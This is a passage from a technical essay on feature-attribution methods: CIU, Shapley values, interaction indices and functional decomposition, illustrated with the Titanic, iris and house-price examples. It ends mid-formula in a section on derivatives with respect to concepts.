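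That remedy fails for an average case, such as $0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ with both inputs at their means, because every member also scores zero. Främling calls this a "null explanation". In a larger test, Främling used the linear function $0.4x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3 + 0.1x_4$ with every input at 0.5. CIU returned the four weights as importances. The mean Shapley and LIME scores over 50 runs were all within 0.004 of zero, and even the signs of the scores changed from run to run, so a bar chart from a single run would show only noise. Contextual influence was exactly zero for all four variables, so the zeros come from measuring influence, not from anything specific to Shapley values. A concept made of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have an importance of 0.7 and an influence of 0.

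The third premise, about readers, has the least support. Patil and Främling do not test how people read a score of zero, and Främling lists user studies as future work. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) says that empirical studies have found CIU explanations easier to interpret than others and closer to human intuition. This broader claim about the method does not settle whether readers confuse "no influence" with "no importance". If they do, a clearer label on the chart might prevent the confusion.

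### The Titanic passenger

Patil and Främling illustrate their argument with "Johnny D", an eight-year-old boy travelling alone in first class on a ticket that cost 72. Their random forest, which classified 81.1% of the test passengers correctly, gave him a 63.6% chance of survival. The paper reports importances and utilities, from which one can work out the lowest and highest probabilities that each variable or concept could produce:

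| Variable or concept | Importance | Utility | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings and spouses | 0.256 | 0.992 | 0.382 | 0.638 |
| Parents and children | 0.244 | 0 | 0.636 | 0.880 |
| FAMILY | 0.498 | 0.510 | 0.382 | 0.880 |
| Cabin class | 0.212 | 0.698 | 0.488 | 0.700 |
| Fare | 0.166 | 0.434 | 0.564 | 0.730 |
| WEALTH | 0.388 | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.820 |

The importance of FAMILY, 0.498, is almost exactly the sum of its members' importances, 0.500. The last two columns show that having no siblings aboard is nearly the best value for this boy, so changing it can do little except lower his chances. Having no parents aboard is the worst value, so changing it can only raise them. The two ranges lie end to end, and changing both variables together produced no prediction outside them. The importance also has no direction. FAMILY is a set of two variables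 here, and a reader cannot tell from the number whether a larger family would have helped.

The importances of the members of WEALTH sum to 0.378, which is also close to the concept's 0.388, but only by an accident of sampling. When Patil and Främling explain WEALTH by its members, they report that fare covers 0.66 of the concept's range, so its importance is 0.66 × 0.388 = 0.256, not 0.166. The utility they give there, 0.281, implies the same lowest probability as before, 0.564, but a highest probability of 0.820. The first sample evidently did not include the fares that give this boy the highest probability. With the wider range, the members' importances sum to 0.468, well above the concept's 0.388. For the same passenger and what appears to be the same model, Främling reports an importance for fare of 0.210, averaged over 50 runs.

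The influence scores need correcting too. Patil and Främling give 0.08 for FAMILY and 0.04 for WEALTH, but their formula, with a reference utility of 0.5, gives 0.498 × 0.010 ≈ 0.005 and 0.388 × 0.026 ≈ 0.010. In an earlier comparison, Främling and colleagues doubled the scale so that influence could run from −1 to 1, but doubling gives only 0.010 and 0.020. The corrected scores are even closer to zero, which strengthens the argument. The members of FAMILY have influences of about 0.126 and −0.122, which almost cancel. In WEALTH, cabin class has an influence of 0.042, and fare has −0.011 or −0.056, depending on the sample.

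The paper gives a utility of 1.666 for the port where the boy boarded. This must be a misprint, because the sample always includes the current input, so the current output cannot exceed the highest output found and the utility cannot exceed 1. The paper's list with FAMILY and WEALTH gives 1 for the same port.

### How importances combine

In the 2022 paper, Främling proves that if the sample is large enough, adding variables to a group never narrows its range. The importance of a group is therefore at least that of its most important member. We can't infer anything more about the group's importance from its members' importances, as simple functions of two variables show. The table compares Shapley values at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), to importances when each variable can be 0 or 1. Exclusive-or returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

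| Function | Shapley value of each variable | Shapley value of the pair | Importance of each variable | Importance of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AND | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Exclusive-or is a good example for critics of influence scores. In either order, adding the first variable raises the output from 0 to 1 and adding the second lowers it back to 0, so each variable's average contribution is zero. The pair also scores zero because the output at (1, 1) equals the output at the baseline. But changing either variable alone would flip the output, so each has an importance of 1. These importances sum to 2, while the pair's importance is 1. Contextual influence is not zero here. The output is the worst possible, so each variable and the pair all get 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5.

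With OR, each Shapley value is 0.5, but neither variable can change the output while the other stays at 1. Both contextual importances are therefore 0, and the utilities are undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A CIU explanation limited to single variables would be as uninformative as the Shapley explanation of exclusive-or. Measuring the pair together solves the problem, provided the analyst knows which variables to pair.

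In real models, too, a concept's importance can be less or more than the sum of its members' importances. Främling trained a neural network to identify three species of iris from the length and width of the petals and sepals, then explained its output for one flower. For the species Versicolor, petal length and petal width had importances of 0.640 and 0.388, but the concept that combined them had 0.895, less than their sum. For Setosa, the members had 0.314 and 0.061 and the concept had 0.408, more than their sum. The importance of all four inputs together ranged from 0.869 to 0.927. With every input free to vary, it should be 1 if the output can reach both 0 and 1. Either the output never reaches those limits or the 1,000 random samples missed them.

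Patil and Främling's formal theory of concepts does not fit these results well. One of their five axioms for groups of features is additivity, the condition that linear models satisfy. If additivity holds everywhere, each set's value is the sum of its variables' individual values, and every Harsanyi dividend for two or more variables is zero. The axiom therefore rules out the interactions that led them to turn to CIU, and they say later in the paper that additivity fails for most machine-learning models.

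Another of the paper's axioms, called efficiency, adds a further problem by setting the value of the full set, N, equal to the sum of the values of all its subsets. With three variables and additivity, the single variables sum to v(N) and the three pairs sum to 2v(N). The axiom then requires v(N) = 3v(N), so v(N) must be 0. The same happens with any larger number of variables, and since the paper does not allow negative values, every set then has a value of zero. Using dividends instead of values would repair the axiom, because the dividends of any game sum to the value of the full set. These problems don't affect the calculation of importance and utility, which does not use the axioms, but they undermine the claim that the paper has given concepts in CIU a foundation in game theory.

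### What a range leaves out

A range has the same width whether its extreme values are common or occur once in a million cases. Suppose a model returns $x_1 + x_2$ and both variables range from 0 to 1 in the data. Each has an importance of 0.5. If the analyst takes the ranges from the data, one new record with $x_2 = 9$ changes the importances to 0.1 and 0.9 for every record. In a large data set, Shapley values based on average outputs would hardly change.

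This may explain a result that Främling reports for the Adult data set, where a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Averaged over many people, capital gains accounted for 29.9% of total importance under CIU, 14.0% under Shapley values and 9.9% under permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when one variable's values are shuffled. Främling points out that a favorable value for capital gains greatly raises the predicted probability of a high income. But large capital gains are rare, so the variable has little effect on most people's predictions, even though it could greatly change almost anyone's.

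The sampling can also produce impossible people. In the Titanic data, cabin class includes deck crew and restaurant staff, and CIU tries every category, so its calculation for Johnny D includes an eight-year-old member of the deck crew. For WEALTH, it combines that job with every sampled ticket price. Främling replies that such inputs are no problem for models that cannot produce outputs outside the permitted range, such as random forests. This keeps importance at or below 1, but it does not make the model's output for an eight-year-old deckhand meaningful. Kernel SHAP and LIME have the same difficulty, as Främling notes, but CIU is more exposed to it because one strange output can set the end of a range.

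Främling suggests using only samples close to the training data and leaves this to future research. This restriction would change what the importances mean. Suppose a model returns $x_1 + x_2$ and the two variables are always equal. Neither can change without the other in a realistic input, so each would have an importance of 0 and the pair would have 1. For strongly dependent variables, only the concept would have a useful score.

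Restricting the samples would also stop contextual importance from depending on how the data are recorded. For example, a credit model might output the number of payments less than three months late. If a bank records this count and the count of longer delays, each from 0 to 40, sampling both gives outputs from 0 to 40. If the bank instead records the total, from 0 to 80, and the longer delays, the model must subtract the longer delays from the total, and sampling the two independently gives outputs from −40 to 80. A group's Shapley value does not change under such a conversion, provided the analyst also converts the baseline.

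Comparing the utilities of two cases requires similar care. Främling grouped many of the 80 features of a house-price model into concepts such as Garage, Basement and House condition. This keeps the chart readable and gives a joint importance to correlated features that seem unimportant individually. To explain why the model priced one house at about $740,000 and another at $568,000, Främling used one house's utilities as the reference for the other and found the first house's basement about 14% better. But each utility is a position in a range that depends on the rest of the house, so the 14% is not the change in price from exchanging the two basements.

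### Comparisons with SHAP and LIME

Främling and colleagues compared the three methods on three data sets, using random forests for the iris and Titanic data and gradient boosting for Boston house prices. They applied two tests to one case from each data set. A high output should come with strongly positive total influence, and the explanation should match how the output changes when the inputs change.

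CIU's influence scores and the Shapley values were almost identical for the iris and similar for the house. LIME did worse. Its linear model fitted the iris classifier poorly, with an R² below 0.1 for all three species. For the house, it ranked a yes/no variable for bordering the Charles River as the most important feature, which Främling and colleagues call a clear error. They also criticize the Shapley values for the boy on the Titanic, whose predicted survival probability was 0.61, for being almost all positive and overestimating the effect of age.

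Neither test is neutral. The second checks explanations against plots of the output as one input varies, and CIU takes its values from these plots, so CIU passes by construction. As for the first, the Shapley values must sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. In the later random forest that Främling used for the same boy, the prediction was 61.0% and the average survival probability was 40.4%, so the method should return a positive total of about 0.2.

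The 2023 experiments by Främling cover two known functions and two real data sets. For each, Främling estimated the overall importance of every variable 50 times, averaging contextual importance and absolute Shapley values over 1,000 randomly chosen cases for the functions and 500 for the real data. The running times in seconds were:

| Model | Contextual importance | Shapley values | Permutation importance |
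|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 713 | 27,786 | 1,460 |
| Non-linear function | 618 | 35,501 | 1,861 |
| Titanic | 6,463 | 15,009 | 203 |
| Adult | 3,314 | 25,111 | 1,291 |

CIU was between about 2 and 57 times as fast as the Shapley estimates, and its results varied less. For the linear function, both methods recovered the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0 for CIU and up to 0.05 for Shapley values. On the Titanic data, the importance of sex was 0.236 under CIU, 0.244 under permutation importance and 0.479 under Shapley values. The differences in speed and variance are partly due to the software, because Främling used a general sampling method for the Shapley values and excluded faster methods made for particular kinds of model, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees.

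The Shapley values that Främling reports for Johnny D sum to 0.754, although the prediction was 0.636. If they were ordinary Shapley values, the average survival probability would have to be negative, so they must have been rescaled or contain a large estimation error. The contextual influences in the same table are twice what the printed formula gives. The sizes of these numbers therefore do not reliably support Främling's conclusion that Shapley values overemphasise the boy's age.

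None of these experiments compares scores for groups. Främling and colleagues left out concepts, saying that LIME and Shapley values have none, although one of them, Martin Jullum, published groupShapley in the same year. Främling restricts the 2023 tests to single features. The non-linear function in those tests is a sum of four one-variable functions, so it contains no interactions. A fair test would use models with known interactions and give both methods the same groups.

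Even then, the two methods would be suited to different questions. Johnny D's parents could use Shapley values to learn why the model rated his chances above the average passenger's, and CIU to learn what could have changed those chances. In *Generation of Explanatory Content and Requirements for Social XAI*, Främling, Thommes and Wrede (2026) list questions that a person might ask in a dialogue about a decision, assess how well different methods can be used to answer them, and use CIU to illustrate answers to most of them.

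## What additive scores leave out about how variables combine

Neither Shapley values nor contextual importance shows how a model combines its variables, so the scores cannot identify which concept the model uses. For example, at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the product $x_1x_2$, the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and the maximum $\max(x_1, x_2)$ all return 1, and each variable scores 1/2 in all three models.

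| Model | Output with x₁ only | Output with x₂ only | Output with both | Score of each variable | Score of the pair | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |

A score for the pair does not distinguish the models, because in a model with only two variables it is always the prediction minus the baseline output. Yet if $x_1$ drops to 0, the product drops to 0 and the average to 1/2, while the maximum stays at 1. Only the last column of the table distinguishes the models. It shows the surplus from combining the variables, which is the output with both minus what each variable adds on its own.

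### Discrete derivatives

This surplus is a discrete derivative, the counterpart of a mixed partial derivative for functions of sets. It starts from the marginal contribution $\Delta_i v(T) = v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)$. Taking the difference again, this time with respect to a second feature j, gives

$$\Delta_{ij} v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

This is the contribution of i when j is present minus its contribution when j is absent. In the same way, the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$ measures how quickly the derivative with respect to $x_1$ changes as $x_2$ moves. It is 1 everywhere for the product and 0 everywhere for the average. With a fixed baseline and a smooth function of two variables, the discrete derivative is the total of the mixed derivative over the rectangle between the baseline and the input:

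$$\Delta_{12} v(\emptyset) = \int_{x'_1}^{x_1}\int_{x'_2}^{x_2} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}\, dx_2\, dx_1$$

For the product at (2, 3), the mixed derivative is 1 over a rectangle of area 6, so the interaction is 6.

Repeating the step gives a discrete derivative $\Delta_S v(T)$ for a set S of any size. When T is empty, the derivative equals the Harsanyi dividend of S. When T contains other features, the derivative also includes the dividends of the larger sets formed by adding some of those features to S.

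An interaction of 1 still does not show that the function is a product. The minimum of the two inputs and their geometric mean, $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$, also return 1 at (1, 1) and 0 when either input is 0. Any method that uses only the four outputs where each input is 0 or 1 must therefore give all three functions the same scores. At (1, 4), the interaction is 4 for the product, 1 for the minimum and 2 for the geometric mean, so an analyst would have to compare explanations at several input points to identify how the variables combine.

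The interaction also depends on the rule for missing variables. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and have a mean of 0. Under the conditional average, knowing either variable is enough to predict the output of the model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. This model then has an interaction of −1 at (1, 1), the same as the maximum, even though it is additive. With a fixed baseline or the marginal average, an additive model never has an interaction.

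### Interaction indices and joint Shapley values

With three or more features, the discrete derivative of a pair can depend on which other features are present, so a single score for the pair has to combine several values. An explanation also usually scores only sets of up to k features, where k is its order, and needs a rule for the interactions among larger sets. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and efficiency no longer determine a unique answer once sets receive scores, and methods differ in which conditions they add or replace.

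The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages the discrete derivatives of a set S:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(M-|S|-|T|)!}{(M-|S|+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T)$$

The Shapley interaction index keeps linearity, symmetry and the dummy property but replaces efficiency with a recursive axiom. For a pair of features i and j, this axiom sets the interaction equal to the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i in a game where j is absent. Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values. These already sum to the whole amount to be explained, so adding the interactions normally gives the wrong total.

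Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restore efficiency. A set smaller than k gets only its own dividend, $\Delta_S v(\emptyset)$. A set of size k gets an average over orders of arrival, in which T contains the features that arrive before every member of S:

$$I_k(S) = \frac{k}{M} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{M-1}{|T|}} \qquad \text{for } |S| = k$$

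The Shapley-Taylor index scores sets of up to k features. It adds an axiom, interaction distribution, under which a pure interaction among more than k features adds nothing to the scores of sets smaller than k and is split equally among the sets of k features within it. The index is named after the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. The scores of the smaller sets correspond to the derivatives, taken with all features absent, and the scores of the sets of size k correspond to the remainder.

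Faith-Shap starts from another property of Shapley values: they are the best additive approximation to the value function under a certain weighting. Tsai and colleagues extend the approximation to sets of up to k features by choosing scores $E_T$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\,|T| \le k} E_T\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

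The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set, which guarantees efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that the resulting index is the only best-fit index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and efficiency. For k = 1, it gives the ordinary Shapley values.

Joint Shapley values measure a set's average contribution, $v(T \cup S) - v(T)$, without subtracting what its members contribute separately. Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley values*, derive them by extending Shapley's axioms to sets and prove that they are unique for any order of explanation $k$, the maximum set size. If features are added alone or in blocks of up to $k$, with every possible next addition equally likely, a set's score is its average contribution when added as a block, multiplied by the probability that it is added this way.

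For k = 2, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, the methods give these scores:

| Method | x₁x₂: each variable | x₁x₂: pair | Average: each variable | Average: pair | x₁x₂x₃: each variable | x₁x₂x₃: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
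| Joint Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/18 | 1/18 |

Unlike joint Shapley values, the interaction indices distinguish the product from the average. Joint Shapley values can also give a pair a lower score than either of its members, as they do for the product of three variables. In that case, a pair adds to the output only if its two variables arrive together after the third, which has a probability of 1/18.

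The interaction indices differ on the product of three variables because its only dividend belongs to a set larger than k. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for exaggerating such interactions. Their example is $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, again with every input at 1, where one would expect a main effect of 1 for each variable and a total interaction of c. Shapley-Taylor returns these values, splitting the interaction into c/3 for each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2.

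To restore the correct total, Dhamdhere and colleagues subtract half of each pair's interaction from the Shapley value of each member. They report a main effect of 1 − c/3, but each variable has a Shapley value of 1 + c/3 and belongs to two pairs, each with an interaction of c/2, so the main effect should be 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. Their objection that the main effect becomes negative when c is large still holds. It also applies to Faith-Shap, which gives the same values for pairs and variables.

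Tsai and colleagues reply with a task for 11 people. One person working alone produces nothing, while a larger team produces one unit per person, minus a loss p for every pair in the team. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the actual one unit per person and loss of 0.1 per pair. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody produces anything alone. The 55 pairs must then share the full team's output of 5.5, so each gets +0.1, although each pair causes a loss. With p = 0.2, the full team produces nothing, and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0.

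Shapley-Taylor measures exactly what small sets of features do on their own, while Faith-Shap approximates the output of all coalitions. When limited to sets of at most k features, both can still give the same scores to functions that combine larger sets differently. Consider a majority vote among three features, which returns 1 when at least two are present. For k = 2, Faith-Shap gives each feature 1/3 and each pair 0, the same scores it gives the average of the three features. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3, the same scores it gives their product. Scoring the set of all three features as well would distinguish these functions.

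### Group scores, interaction scores and functional decomposition

A group score measures the total effect of a group of variables, while an interaction score measures only the surplus from combining them. For the average of two variables, the pair has a group score of 1 and an interaction score of 0. WEALTH could also have a large group score in a model that just adds an effect of fare to an effect of cabin class. Or it could have a group score of zero despite a strong interaction, if the surplus cancelled out the separate effects.

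Functional decomposition puts both kinds of score in one framework. It writes the model as a sum of components, one for each set of variables:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x_S), \qquad f_S(x_S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x_T)$$

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* shows that, for a single prediction, the functional ANOVA components are the Harsanyi dividends of cooperative game theory. Attribution methods differ in how they remove variables, whether they score single features, groups or interactions, and how much of the components involving additional variables they include in each score.

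The paper's example is $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, where the variables are independent with a mean of 0. At (1, 1, 1), every term is a component with a value of 1. The scores below measure the effect when the remaining variables are missing, when they are present, and under a Shapley-type average of such cases:

| What the score measures | Others missing | Averaged | Others present |
|---|---|---|---|
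| x₁ | 1 | 11/6 | 3 |
| The group {x₁, x₂} | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| The interaction of x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The averaged scores are, from top to bottom, the Shapley value, the group's Shapley value against $x_3$, and the Shapley interaction index. The group score includes the separate terms $x_1$ and $x_2$, which the interaction score omits.

In a model of California house prices, the paper measures how much of the variation in predictions each feature explains. Latitude and longitude were both important, but their interaction was negative, which indicates they are partly redundant. Median income had almost no effect by itself but a strong effect in combination with other features, particularly latitude and longitude. Scoring the two coordinates as a single LOCATION group would hide their redundancy.

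The paper also explains a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Although the word "but" lowered the rating by itself, its Shapley value was positive because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, reach a similar result for a broad class of methods that remove features. Under mild conditions, three choices define such a method: the behaviour to explain, the decomposition, and the weights that combine its parts into scores. The framework covers Shapley-Taylor and also methods not derived from game theory, such as permutation importance. It makes the differences between methods explicit, but an analyst must still decide which question to ask.

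### Second-order attributions

Integrated gradients has the same blind spot as Shapley values: at (1, 1), it also gives both variables 1/2 for the product and for the average. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* extends the method by applying it twice. The score of a variable depends on the input, so it is itself a function of all the variables. If $A_i$ stands for the operation that turns a model into the score function of variable i, the second-order attribution is

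$$a_{ij}(x) = A_iA_jf(x)$$

For two different variables and a baseline x′, this becomes

$$a_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + st(x-x')\bigr)\,ds\,dt$$

The method therefore averages mixed derivatives along the line from the baseline to the input, whereas integrated gradients averages first derivatives. The result matches an earlier method, Integrated Hessians. Applying the operation a third time gives scores for triples of variables, and so on.

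For the product with the baseline (0, 0), the first step gives each variable the score function $x_1x_2/2$, and the second step splits each score function equally between the two variables. At (1, 1), all four attributions $a_{11}$, $a_{12}$, $a_{21}$ and $a_{22}$ are 1/4. For the average, $a_{11}$ and $a_{22}$ are 1/2 and the mixed attributions are 0. The attributions in each row sum to the variable's first-order score, and all four sum to the prediction minus the baseline output.

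The product's mixed attributions sum to 1/2, while the interaction indices Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap assign the full 1 to the pair. The other half appears in $a_{11}$ and $a_{22}$, although neither variable has any effect without the other. A repeated attribution such as $a_{11}$ therefore does not measure what $x_1$ does on its own. The geometric mean also has all four attributions equal to 1/4 at (1, 1), so applying the operation twice does not distinguish it from the product.

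The paper tests the method on 500 noisy samples from

$$3x_1x_2x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_5x_6 + x_6x_7x_8$$

It fits a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model, and recovers the expected second- and third-order interactions. In a second experiment, on 416 house valuations in Taipei, distance to the metro, number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from three houses. The model also passes its output through a nonlinear link function, which can create interactions between variables that are only added together before the function is applied.

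### Groups taken from the model's structure

*Shapley Sets* (2023) recursively decomposes the function, puts interacting variables into the same group, and gives each group one score. For $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the groups are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$. The method splits the average into two single-variable groups but keeps the product's variables together, so the grouping distinguishes the two models even though their Shapley values do not.

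When variables in different groups don't interact, the scores of the variables in each group add up to the group's score, provided the baseline is fixed. The analyst also cannot merge or split groups to make a variable look less influential.

However, such groups need not correspond to concepts that people use. The function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ cannot be split into parts with no variable in common, so all three variables form one group even though $x_1$ and $x_3$ do not interact. A logistic function of a sum also puts all its variables in one group. A random forest trained on the Titanic data could easily group fare with age and sex, leaving no group that matches WEALTH. The groups also do not show how their variables combine, since two variables form a group whether the function takes their maximum or their product.

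### The impossibility theorems

Additive scores can also fail to show how the output responds to a single variable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for all methods that are complete (also called efficient) and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of one-variable functions, each variable gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

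The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary in an interval around its current value, and that the baseline data include values outside the small neighbourhood the user asks about. The class of possible models must contain functions with any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood and two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this condition.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. The user applies some test to the scores. Its specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis among models for which it is true, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among models for which the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

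$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip that ignores the model already achieves equality, so no test based on the scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof constructs models that have the same score but behave in opposite ways near the input. In one dimension, with baseline 0 and input 1, the function f(x) = x has a score of 1. A second function rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls and passes through 1 at x = 1. It also has a score of 1, because the score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1. A small increase in x from 1 raises the first function and lowers the second.

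The theorem covers any question about how the output changes when the feature moves near its current value. Bilodeau and colleagues work out three such tasks:

- Local sensitivity: whether a small change in the feature changes the output by more than a given amount.
- Recourse: whether a person should increase or decrease the feature to get a higher output.
- Spurious features: whether the output depends at all on a feature that it ought to ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

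The theorem also extends to groups of features. For local sensitivity, the gradient always succeeds if the neighbourhood is small enough. The theorem does not cover how a prediction differs from a baseline, which Shapley values describe directly. It also does not cover contextual importance, whose scores need not add up to a particular total. An exact contextual importance of zero means that the output stays constant over the feature's allowed range.

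A guarantee for every possible model is a demanding standard, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and under a condition on the baseline, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets and tested the attribution methods on recourse and spurious features, for changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on image data.

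Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on many changed inputs. Groups of features need far more runs than single features. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the task is to detect whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, a sensitivity above 90% requires five model runs. They give a figure of roughly 20,000 runs for ten features that change together.

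### Replies and the cost of higher orders

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) show when SHAP does work. Using the conditional average, SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if the functional decompositions of those models contain no interactions. Faith-Shap of order k succeeds if and only if they contain no interactions among more than k variables. As a practical check, Enouen and Liu suggest training a generalized additive model, which is a sum of one-variable functions. If this model is as accurate as the original, SHAP explanations can generally be trusted on that data set.

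The difficulty remains for the scores at a single input. The two one-dimensional functions above have identical scores at x = 1, even though neither contains interactions. Enouen and Liu define an explanation as a function that gives scores at every input. All those scores together would be enough to recover an additive model completely, but a loan applicant normally sees the scores for only one application.

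The practical check is also weaker than the theorem's condition. Enouen and Liu prove that when variables are correlated, some additive models have interactions under the conditional average, as the average of two equal variables did. A generalized additive model fits these functions perfectly even though they fail the theorem's condition.

Their result does give a reason to move to higher orders when interactions matter, but the explanations quickly become long. With M variables, an explanation of order k contains

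$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{M}{j}$$

scores. For 50 variables, this is 50 scores at order 1, 1,275 at order 2, 20,875 at order 3 and 251,175 at order 4. Treating five groups as the players reduces the number at order 2 to 15, at the price of hiding interactions inside the groups.

Computation also grows with the number of variables in a set, because the dividend of a set of s variables requires the values of $2^s$ coalitions, or four for a pair. Indices that average over all the other variables require the values of all $2^M$ coalitions, as exact Shapley values do, unless they are approximated. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap by regression and found this more efficient than estimating other indices.

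For text models, Dhamdhere and colleagues used integrated gradients to select a few influential words, then computed interactions only among those words. They found useful pairs, including a negation in a film review, but selecting variables by their individual scores can miss interactions. For example, a variable in an exclusive-or can have a Shapley value of zero, so screening by Shapley values could discard both the variable and its interaction.

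## Partial derivatives with respect to a function of several variables

Group scores, contextual importance and interaction indices all treat a concept as a set of variables. If the concept is instead a quantity c(x) computed from the variables, such as $x_1 + x_2$, we can measure its effect by how fast the output f changes as c increases. But c can be increased by changing different variables, separately or together, and the rate depends on which variables change and in what proportions.

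### Choosing a direction

Suppose that the variables change together along a line $x + tv$. The direction v lists how fast each variable moves, and t measures how far the input has travelled. The output then changes at the rate

$$\nabla f(x) \cdot v = \sum_i v_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

which *A note on the multivariable chain rule* calls the directional derivative. The concept changes at the rate $\nabla c(x) \cdot v$. The derivative of f with respect to c along v is the first rate divided by the second. Doubling v doubles both rates, so we can choose its length to make c rise at a rate of 1:

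$$\left.\frac{df}{dc}\right|_v = \nabla f(x) \cdot v, \qquad \text{where } \nabla c(x) \cdot v = 1$$

For $f = x_1x_2$ and $c = x_1 + x_2$ at (2, 3), the gradients are $\nabla f = (3, 2)$ and $\nabla c = (1, 1)$. The two entries of v must sum to 1, so every permitted direction has the form $(s, 1-s)$. The derivative is

$$3s + 2(1-s) = 2 + s$$

Since s can be any number, so can the derivative. With s = −3, for example, $x_1$ falls by 3 for every 4 that $x_2$ rises. The sum increases by 1 and the product falls at a rate of 1.

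If neither variable may fall, s lies between 0 and 1 and the derivative between 2 and 3. More generally, suppose that c rises with every variable and that no variable may fall. The derivative is then a weighted average of the ratios

$$\frac{\partial f/\partial x_i}{\partial c/\partial x_i}$$

each of which is the answer when $x_i$ alone changes. The smallest and largest ratios therefore give the range of possible answers.

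### Companion variables

People seldom specify a direction. They say what stays the same, and for a function of two variables, one companion variable is enough to determine v. The product has these derivatives with respect to the sum at (2, 3):

| Companion variable | Direction v | f in terms of c and the companion | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | (1, 0) | (c − x₂)x₂ | 3 |
| x₁ | (0, 1) | x₁(c − x₁) | 2 |
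| Difference, k = x₁ − x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | (c² − k²)/4 | 2.5 |
| Ratio, r = x₁/x₂ | (0.4, 0.6) | rc²/(1 + r)² | 2.4 |
| Sum of squares, q = x₁² + x₂² | (3, −2) | (c² − q)/2 | 5 |

Each derivative is an ordinary partial derivative of the formula beside it. The last derivative is not between 2 and 3 because $x_2$ must decrease to keep the sum of squares constant.

One can also compute these derivatives without rewriting f. *Extrinsic and intrinsic curvatures in thermodynamic geometry* (2016) gives a general formula, which for a companion k is

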